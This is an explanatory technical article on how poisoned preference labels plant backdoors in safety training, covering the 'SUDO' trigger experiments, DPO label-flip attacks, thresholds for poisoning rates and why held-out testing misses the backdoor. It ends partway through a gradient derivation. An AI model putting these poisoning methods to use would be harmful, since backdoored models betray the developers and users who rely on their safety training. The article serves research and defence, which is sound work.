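# How poisoned preference data affects the generalisation of safety training

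## How preference labels become safety behaviour, and what a poisoner can change

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. This phase, called pretraining, does not by itself teach the model to decline dangerous requests. The model learns to refuse, and learns most of the manners users notice in a chatbot, in a later phase called post-training. Much of post-training uses preference data, in which each record shows which of two answers to the same prompt someone marked as better.

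In preference data poisoning, someone who takes part in the labelling, or who can alter the dataset afterwards, deliberately marks the worse answer as the better one. The attacker usually controls only a small share of the training examples (the poisoning rate), so most of the dataset is still labelled honestly. The main uncertainty is how a model trained on this data generalises to prompts that aren't in the dataset.

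### From example answers to preference pairs

The usual sequence of training steps became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps: train the model to imitate good answers, learn a score from human comparisons of answers, then train the model towards high scores. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Details have changed since 2022, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes post-training in these terms.

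Imitation comes first, under the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good example answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its example answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. For InstructGPT this dataset held about 13,000 prompts.

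People can compare answers faster and more easily than they can write good ones, so the developer next has the model produce several answers to a prompt and asks a person which are better. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so a preference dataset contains contradictory labels even without an attack.

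For safety training, the annotator picks the less harmful of two answers. Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which many poisoning experiments use, contains a large set of these judgements. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that a single annotator both chose the prompt and ranked the two answers in HH. A dishonest annotator would therefore control both the prompt and the ranking.

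### The reward model

Human labels cover a few tens of thousands of prompts, but training needs a judgement on every answer the model might produce. Developers therefore use a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. They usually start from the SFT model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a score.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

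$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap, in other words, is the logarithm of the odds. The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, learns by minimising

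$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

This formula has no term for harm. The labels alone determine which way the scores move, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a pair (a label flip) reverses the direction for that pair.

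A reward model is useful because it generalises to cases nobody labelled, but it may generalise from false labels in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on.

### Training against the score

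In the third step the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

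Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces, and it is zero when the models are identical. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this difference. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model can't score reliably.

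The reinforcement learning step uses prompts without human labels (31,000 of them in InstructGPT's PPO dataset), so a false label can affect the finished model only through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr found that reward models are much easier to poison than the models trained on their rewards.

The objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

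where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal finished model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its score. A small $\beta$ makes the multiplication more extreme.

### The shortcut: direct preference optimisation

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it is not needed. If one solves the last equation for the reward, the result is $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, and minimising it is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

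$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The average is again over the preference pairs. The quantity $s(x,y)$ replaces the reward model's score. It is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. It doesn't need a separate reward model or freshly generated answers.

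In DPO, each preference pair, including any poisoned one, acts directly on the finished model, with no reward model in between. The more strongly the model currently favours the response labelled as worse, the more that pair changes it. Once a model has learned to favour safe answers, pairs with flipped labels therefore change it most.

A flipped label can also affect training twice. When no SFT model exists for a preference dataset, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making one by training a model to imitate the chosen answers. This step trains the model to imitate the harmful answer in a flipped pair, and DPO then uses the same pair as a comparison.

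### Who supplies the labels

About 40 contractors produced InstructGPT's labels. The workforce is now far larger, and most of it is outside the laboratories. Surge AI, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS that cites Fast Company. Mercor, Outlier and similar brokers also recruit contractors to write prompts and grade answers, as Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as the work it buys through such platforms.

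Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a risk report by the company. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic judged that before April 2026 a malicious actor could probably have got hired at one of those vendors. Anthropic was worried that contractors might extract dangerous help from the models, and its review found no clearly concerning misuse, but someone planning to give dishonest labels would have faced the same vetting.

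Some developers restrict who annotates sensitive prompts. The consortium behind the Polish model family described in *PLLuM* (2025) used both its own members and contracted annotators, but gave prompts on toxic, controversial or adversarial subjects only to specially trained annotators from NASK, a Polish research institute.

Some preference data comes from sources other than paid annotators. Developers and researchers download public datasets such as HH and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which derives from Reddit. Users also contribute data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that chats may enter training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers cannot always verify the integrity of third-party data.

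Other models increasingly do the labelling, in large part because it is cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. In their pipeline, one model writes two answers to a prompt, a second model compares them 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Human data never gave a better result than synthetic data at the same budget. Using a model as the judge removes the risk of dishonest crowdworkers, but a bias in a single judge can affect every label in the dataset.

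Some training uses no preference labels, so a poisoner has none to flip. Reinforcement learning can instead base its reward on an automatic check, such as whether a program compiles and prints the right output or whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. Sanderson and colleagues therefore leave group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that developers often pair with rule-checked rewards, out of their preference stages and consider it robust to preference poisoning under their assumptions. But few activities outside software give such clear feedback, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who train AI, and companies pay professionals to write grading criteria instead. A compiler cannot check whether an answer to a distressed user is safe, so this part of training still depends on the judgement of a person or a model.

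### What a poisoner can change

The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiments is an annotator who submits prompts, sees two answers the model generated, and labels the more harmful one as preferred. The annotator cannot write the answers or score the outputs the model later produces during PPO, since the reward model scores those.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, define an attacker with less freedom, who can swap the labels on at most $K$ of $N$ existing pairs but cannot add or rewrite any text. The attacker may choose the pairs strategically, so the flips differ from random annotation mistakes.

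An annotator who writes prompts can insert a trigger, such as an odd word at the end, that is meant to switch on the planted behaviour. An attacker who can only swap labels can't add anything to the prompts, but flipping the labels on every pair about one subject could make that subject work as a trigger.

We can describe the possible outcomes by a margin, which is the safe answer's score minus the harmful answer's score. The margin is positive when the safe answer scores higher. For a model trained with DPO, the score is $s(x,y)$.

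| What the model learns | Margin on untriggered prompts | Margin on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe everywhere | Positive | Positive |
| Safe unless triggered | Positive | Negative |
| Less safe in general | Lower than after clean training, perhaps negative | Lower than after clean training, perhaps negative |

Rando and Tramèr's attacker wants to plant a backdoor, which leaves a model safe unless a trigger appears in the prompt. The aim is for the reward model to rank answers correctly on ordinary prompts and in reverse on prompts that contain the trigger. A developer who tests only untriggered prompts may notice a general loss of safety, but can't tell a backdoored model from one that is safe everywhere.

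### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 nearly identical pairs, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and an attacker flips 50 of them. There is no trigger. Because the pairs look alike, the reward model has to give them all the same margin $m$, and its total loss is

$$L(m) = -950\,\ln\sigma(m)\;-\;50\,\ln\sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(m)=0.95$, which gives

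$$m=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94$$

The margin still clearly favours the safe answer. Each of the 950 honest pairs pushes $m$ up with a strength of 0.05, and each of the 50 flipped pairs pushes it down with a strength of 0.95, so the pushes balance at 47.5 in each direction. The best margin would be 2.20 with 100 flips, 0.85 with 300 and zero with 500, and it would become negative only if the attacker flipped more than half of the pairs.

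With 1,000 honest labels, the best margin $m$ has no upper limit, but if 50 of them are flipped, it is 2.94. Training towards the score can make the effect of these flips very small. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the formula for the ideal finished model gives odds of $e^{m/\beta}$ in favour of the safe answer. With $\beta=1$, the odds are 19 to 1, the same as the ratio of honest to false labels. With $\beta=0.1$, they are about six trillion to 1.

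If all 50 flipped pairs carry a trigger that none of the other 950 has, the reward model can give triggered and untriggered prompts different margins. It can then learn the rule "safe unless triggered", with a large positive margin without the trigger and a large negative one with it. This rule fits all 1,000 pairs, while "safe everywhere" fits only 950. Enough training can now bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the minimum was about 199 without the trigger. The attacker still controls 5% of the data, but the honest pairs no longer offset the flipped ones because no honest pair contains the trigger.

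This is an idealisation. Real prompts and answers differ, and a large network may memorise 50 unusual examples and learn nothing general from them. Even without a trigger word, the flipped pairs may share a subject or style that separates them from the rest. PPO also stops well short of the ideal solution, and it can only reinforce harmful answers that the model produces. Agreement with the training labels does not determine behaviour on new prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to any triggered request would fit the 1,000 pairs as well as one that does so only for requests resembling the 50 poisoned ones.

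## The 2023 trigger-word experiment on harmlessness labels

In 2023 Rando and Tramèr, of ETH Zurich, tested whether a dishonest annotator could plant a universal backdoor, a single word that would make an otherwise safe chatbot comply with any harmful request. Earlier attacks had narrower aims, such as making a model write negatively about one chosen person or thing. Flipping the labels on 212 preference pairs was enough to corrupt the reward model on prompts containing the trigger word, but the chatbot trained against that reward model picked up the backdoor only when about ten times as many pairs were flipped.

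### Simulating a dishonest annotator

Hiring annotators to compare answers from a model in training would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr altered existing comparisons. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, about 42,500 pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers tried to get harmful answers out of a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and the dataset lists the other as "chosen".

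To simulate a dishonest annotator, Rando and Tramèr took a random share of the pairs, added the word "SUDO" to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels. The share ranged from 0.5% (212 pairs) to 10% (4,253 pairs).

They trained the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 13-billion-parameter (13B) versions of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023. They first ran SFT on each model, using the chosen answers from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, including the poisoned pairs. Both the reward models and the chatbots started from the resulting SFT models. They then used PPO to train the chatbots on the same harmlessness prompts used to train the reward model, so this stage also included triggered prompts.

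### What the reward model learned

Rando and Tramèr scored about 2,200 test pairs twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added to the prompt. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the original annotator considered less harmful.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, untriggered | 7B, triggered | 13B, untriggered | 13B, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
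| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 28% means the reward model usually prefers the harmful answer. A model that ranked 74.4% of pairs correctly without the trigger and reversed every ranking with it would reach 25.6%. The 7B model with 5% poison came close to that. If we assume that reversals were equally common among its right and wrong rankings, it reversed about 95% of them. The same estimate for 0.5% poison is 65%, so the 212 flipped pairs made the reward model unreliable on triggered prompts but came far from reversing all its rankings.

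Accuracy ignores how far apart two scores are, so Rando and Tramèr also looked at the margin, which is the harmless answer's score minus the harmful answer's. In clean reward models, pairs with a large margin still had a large one with the trigger added. As the poisoning rate rose, this relationship turned negative. With the trigger, the models began to score the harmful answer higher in the pairs where they had most strongly favoured the harmless one without it.

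A simplified reward model shows how so few labels can have this effect. Let $h$ be the harmlessness of an answer, let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let the score be

$$r = a\,h + b\,t\,h$$

Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so a fixed bonus for the trigger would cancel out of the margin. Only the product $t\,h$ can make the ranking depend on the trigger. If the two answers differ in harmlessness by $\Delta h$, the margin is $a\,\Delta h$ on untriggered prompts and $(a+b)\,\Delta h$ on triggered ones. For the reward model to learn "safe unless triggered", $a$ must be positive and $a+b$ must be negative.

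Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that in linear reward models like this one, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The gradient determines how each training step changes the parameters. In the example, a flipped triggered pair lowers $a$ and $b$ equally. Thousands of unflipped pairs raise $a$ again, but none of them contains the trigger, so they leave $b$ unchanged. A real reward model is a deep network with billions of parameters, but this may be roughly why accuracy without the trigger hardly changed.

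Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers on the 7B reward model, including a single symbol, a row of question marks and strings of random-looking characters, and got similar results.

Selecting which pairs to flip didn't consistently help the attacker either. With 0.5% poison, random selection lowered triggered accuracy to 42.5%, while flipping only the pairs with the largest difference in harm lowered it to 49.1% and flipping only conversations about murder lowered it to 54.4%. At 3%, both kinds of selection worked better than random selection, lowering accuracy to 29.0% and 30.2% respectively, compared with 38.2%. The test pairs covered other subjects besides murder, so the reward model had applied what it learned from murder conversations to triggered prompts in general. The simplified model would do the same, since $b$ doesn't depend on the subject.

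### Why ordinary testing misses the backdoor

Developers usually check a reward model on pairs kept out of training. The poisoned 7B models scored between 74.0% and 74.6% on untriggered test pairs, slightly better than the clean model.

Testing the reward model on pairs held out from the poisoned dataset would do little to reveal the backdoor. With 0.5% poison, a random sample of 2,200 pairs would contain about 11 triggered ones. Their labels would be flipped too, so a reward model with the backdoor would appear to rank them correctly. Individual errors wouldn't stand out either, because even a clean reward model disagrees with the annotators on more than a quarter of this dataset. A developer also can't filter out the poison by removing harmful text, since the task asks annotators to write harmful prompts.

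Testing the model with the trigger word would expose the backdoor at once, but the developer doesn't know the word. Rando and Tramèr later organised a contest in which participants had to find the triggers in poisoned models.

### What survived in the finished model

Rando and Tramèr measured harm in the finished chatbots with 224 randomly chosen test prompts. Each chatbot answered every prompt with and without the trigger, always choosing the most probable next token. Rando and Tramèr then deleted the trigger from the prompts and scored the answers with a clean 7B reward model, so that any difference in score came from the answers alone.

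This gives two score distributions for each chatbot, and a backdoor shows up as lower scores for the triggered answers. The method doesn't give an attack success rate, because nobody counted how many answers were harmful. The clean reward model agrees with human labels on only 73% of pairs, which is good enough for comparing hundreds of answers but not for judging a single one.

Without poisoned data, PPO made the answers much less harmful than SFT had, and adding "SUDO" to the prompt had no effect. The backdoor appeared when the poisoning rate reached 5%, or about 2,130 pairs, and became stronger at 10%. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr print, chatbots trained with 1% or 4% poisoned data refused triggered requests or claimed not to understand them, while those trained with 5% mostly complied.

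The 7B and 13B chatbots became vulnerable at the same poisoning rate. This is weak evidence that model size doesn't matter, since one model is less than twice as large as the other and both were trained against 7B reward models.

Average scores on untriggered prompts stayed about the same as the poisoning rate rose, so by this measure the attack was well hidden. But in the printed samples, both chatbots trained with 10% poison answered almost every untriggered harmful request with only an ellipsis. The clean reward model scores an ellipsis as harmless, but a developer who read some of the answers would notice that something was wrong. The unpoisoned chatbots were not good assistants either, and often replied to harmful requests with a confused apology.

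Rando and Tramèr suspected that training on harmlessness alone might teach a chatbot to avoid answering. They repeated the experiment at a 3% poisoning rate and found that adding helpfulness data to both reward model training and PPO made no difference to how far the backdoor spread.

### Two ways to succeed with 3%

All these results come from one epoch, or one pass through the PPO prompts. With two epochs, the backdoor also appeared at a 3% poisoning rate, but was weaker than at 5% with one epoch. The chatbot was trained on triggered prompts about 2,550 times in the two-epoch run and about 2,130 times in the one-epoch run. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training.

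The comparison doesn't quite establish this. A second epoch repeats the same prompts and leaves the reward model unchanged. The 7B reward model was also less thoroughly reversed at a 3% poisoning rate than at 5%. Rando and Tramèr never varied the dataset's size, so the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned pairs always rose together.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) did separate the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data, for pretraining and SFT, and came to the opposite conclusion. In its fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If the same were true of RLHF, an attacker would need a smaller share of a larger dataset, and the 5% figure would apply more to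 the 2023 dataset than to the method in general. The 2023 experiment does not show whether this is true of RLHF.

The other way to succeed with only 3% of the data poisoned was to concentrate on one subject. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most harmful conversations about murder, and the trigger then worked well on prompts related to murder but had little effect on other harmful subjects.

The reward model, by contrast, had reversed its rankings on triggered prompts about topics well beyond murder. The two probably differ because PPO rewards only answers to the prompts it uses. All the triggered prompts in this run were about murder, so the chatbot never received a reward for a harmful triggered answer on another topic, such as theft, even if the reward model would have given it one.

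### Why PPO needed more poison than the reward model

Rando and Tramèr offer two reasons why the effect of small doses of poisoned data did not carry over to the finished model. One is that RLHF already has to cope with contradictory labels. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' judgements only about 63% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH are noisy. A method that works with such data might well tolerate another 1% of bad labels.

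*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that random label flips, up to a point, made little difference to reward models' performance on HH and three other datasets. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random label noise averaged 80.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 84.3% without noise. Its accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions was 88.5% with 25% noise and 87.8% with 50% noise.

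But this tolerance did not protect Rando and Tramèr's reward models from 212 pairs with flipped labels, because all of those pairs contained the trigger and no unpoisoned pair did.

There is evidence that PPO doesn't filter out a reward model's errors. If it did, noise tolerance could still explain the results. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a chatbot trained with PPO against a clean reward model won 74.3% of comparisons, and one trained against a noisy reward model won 48.7%. The chatbot trained against the noisy reward model also moved further from the starting model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* likewise describes PPO-style training as amplifying reward errors. The experiment in *Two Minds Better Than One* used helpfulness data and random noise, so it doesn't directly test the backdoor, but it makes noise tolerance a poor explanation for the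 gap.

The second reason is more convincing. During PPO, the attacker neither writes nor labels the answers, so if the chatbot almost never answers a triggered prompt harmfully, even a completely reversed reward model has almost no harmful answers to reinforce.

A theoretical result supports this. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is very slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers that the language model is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. They measure the spread of these scores by their variance. Suppose a chatbot answers a triggered prompt harmfully with probability $p$ and safely otherwise, and harmful answers score $d$ higher than safe ones. The variance is

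$$p\,(1-p)\,d^2$$

At $p=50\%$ this is $0.25\,d^2$, and at $p=1\%$ it is about $0.01\,d^2$, or 25 times smaller. Halving $d$ makes it another four times smaller.

A higher poisoning rate probably raised both quantities in the 2023 experiment. It made the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings, which increased $d$. The SFT data contained the same flipped pairs, so a higher rate may also have made harmful answers to triggered prompts more common before PPO began. At 5% poisoning, one PPO prompt in 20 contained the trigger, compared with one in 200 at 0.5%. Rando and Tramèr expected the extra triggered prompts to help the chatbot discover the rewarded behaviour.

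When the poisoned share of the data rose from 4% to 5%, the finished chatbots went from safe to backdoored, but the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%, so that accuracy alone can't explain the threshold. Part of the jump may be chance, since Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as brittle and had to adjust their training settings to avoid useless output. DPO has no stage in which the model must find the harmful answer itself, and Sanderson and colleagues cite evidence that it is easier to poison than PPO.

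Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that they included the flipped pairs in the SFT data for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they give no figures for that case. Sanderson and colleagues later found that poisoning only the reward model, at 5%, had almost no effect after PPO. The 5% threshold is therefore best read as the rate needed when an attacker has poisoned both the SFT data and the reward model.

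### Whether PPO made the backdoor universal

When the attack succeeded, the trigger also worked on prompts and subjects that the chatbot had not seen in training. Rando and Tramèr attribute this generalisation to reinforcement learning with PPO. To test this, they trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets with 5% and 10% poison, where the full attack had worked, and found that the trigger did not work on unseen prompts.

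Their experiment supports the narrower claim that SFT on these particular examples was not enough. In the SFT experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the model learned to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise, and it did the same on test questions. It also kept refusing when the prompt contained a similar-looking trigger. Sanderson and colleagues likewise got a trigger to work on unseen harmful questions with SFT alone.

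The training examples may explain the disagreement. In the later experiments, the model was trained on clear refusals without the trigger and harmful compliance with it. Rando and Tramèr's SFT models imitated answers from HH, where the two answers in a pair are often similar, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* notes. Swapping the labels therefore replaced an answer with one that might be only slightly worse, so the trigger predicted a small and inconsistent difference. PPO could have magnified that difference by repeatedly rewarding the more harmful of the chatbot's own answers. On this reading, PPO helped the backdoor generalise from weak examples, but a backdoor can become universal without PPO.

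### How realistic the attack was

Rando and Tramèr assume that developers use the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, as Bai and colleagues did. But Anthropic's PPO run combined 137,000 prompts from the dataset with 369,000 that a language model had written. In such a mixture, 2,130 triggered prompts would make up about 0.4% instead of 5%, unless the language model copied the trigger into its own prompts. The model trained with PPO would then have far fewer chances to learn the backdoor, even if the reward model were just as badly corrupted.

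They also assume that nobody checks for dishonest labels, which was close to Anthropic's practice at the time. Bai and colleagues checked samples of the crowdworkers' writing and banned a few people for very poor work, but didn't select workers by how accurate their labels were. A dishonest annotator who wrote varied, fluent prompts could have passed these checks, although someone reading hundreds of conversations that ended in the same odd word might have become suspicious.

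Rando and Tramèr consider a 5% poisoning rate probably impractical for an attacker. But it may have been practical in Anthropic's early data collection, where roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. If the harmlessness conversations were spread the same way, one especially busy worker or two average ones could have supplied 5% of them.

In a real attack, the annotator would also see answers from the developer's own model, and could look for prompts to which it gave harmful answers and adjust as the model changed. Rando and Tramèr's simulated attacker could not do this, because they trained LLaMA-2 while the answers in HH came from Anthropic's models. Rewarding harmful answers that the model already tends to give might lower the threshold, since such answers would turn up more often during PPO.

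## Flipped labels with and without a trigger in direct preference optimisation

If the 2023 chatbots resisted small amounts of poisoned data because they rarely produced harmful answers for PPO to reward, DPO should be easier to poison, since it doesn't rely on rewarding answers the chatbot produces. A few hundred flipped pairs might be enough to plant a backdoor. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the same data. A few hundred flips had a clear effect only when the prompts contained a trigger and the attacker chose the pairs carefully. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip between a quarter and half of all the labels.

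### Random and selected pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, three open models from 2023 and 2024. For the triggered attack, they copied Rando and Tramèr's design. For the untriggered attack, they flipped the label and left the prompt unchanged.

They chose some sets of pairs at random. To choose the others, they first trained a model with DPO on the unpoisoned data and calculated each pair's margin, defined here as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They then flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest margins, where the clean model had learned the strongest preference.

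They measured the backdoor much as Rando and Tramèr had, using 200 test prompts and a clean reward model. The table gives the average score of the untriggered answers minus that of the triggered ones after five epochs, so a higher number means a stronger backdoor. The figures for Mistral and Gemma come from the longer preprint, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025).

| Poisoning rate | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
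|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough to compromise the model if the attacker selects the pairs, compared with 4–5% if they are chosen at random. Their second measure, in which GPT-4 rated answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), supports this for Llama 2. Answers averaged 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. By the clean reward model's scores, though, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison on Mistral and Gemma, and 1% was needed to match or nearly match 4% random poison on all three models. Selection therefore cut the poison needed by a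 factor of about four, and perhaps eight on the most favourable measure.

More epochs strengthened the backdoor. With 4% random poison, Llama 2's figure rose from 0.41 after two epochs to 3.02 after five. With 0.5% random poison it stayed near zero, so repetition alone didn't make up for the small number of flipped pairs. Lowering $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the starting model, also strengthened the backdoor.

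Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO and PPO gave similar results with 10% random poison, so removing the separate reward model did not in itself make the attack easier. They put the threshold for random poison at roughly 4–5% for both methods. DPO was more vulnerable than PPO when the poisoned pairs were selected rather than random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make selection less effective, but they didn't test this.

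Selecting pairs this way also requires the whole dataset and a model trained on it, so it suits an attacker who can alter a finished dataset better than a single annotator who labels pairs as they arrive. The best pairs to flip differed between models. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 had almost none in common with either. An attacker who ranked the pairs with the wrong model might do little better than by choosing pairs at random.

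### Flips without a trigger

For attacks without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the answers of poisoned and clean models to the same prompts. Flipping the labels of a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. On Mistral, even random flips with a trigger worked significantly better than selected flips without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical for a real attacker, and take this as a reason for developers to check whether anyone has tampered with the prompts.

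Labels that are wrong 50% of the time carry no information about which answer is safer, as in the earlier example of 1,000 similar pairs. A model trained on such data has probably not learned harmlessness from it, which is a serious failure but different from learning to prefer harm.

### What one flip does to the gradient

The fixed gradient shift that Yang and colleagues prove for linear reward models also holds for DPO with a simplified kind of language model, and it helps to explain these numbers. In a log-linear policy, the probability of an answer depends on a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$, such as how harmful or how long it is, and on adjustable weights $\theta$:

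$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y')}}$$

Take an honestly labelled pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, and let $\Delta\psi=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between their features. The sum in the denominator is the same for both answers, so it cancels from their ratio. If the starting model is log-linear too, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the DPO margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one is

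$$z=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\Delta\psi$$

The honest pair contributes $-\log\sigma(z)$ to the loss. Flipping the label changes the sign of the margin, so the contribution becomes $-\log\sigma(-z)$. The two gradients with respect to $\theta$ are

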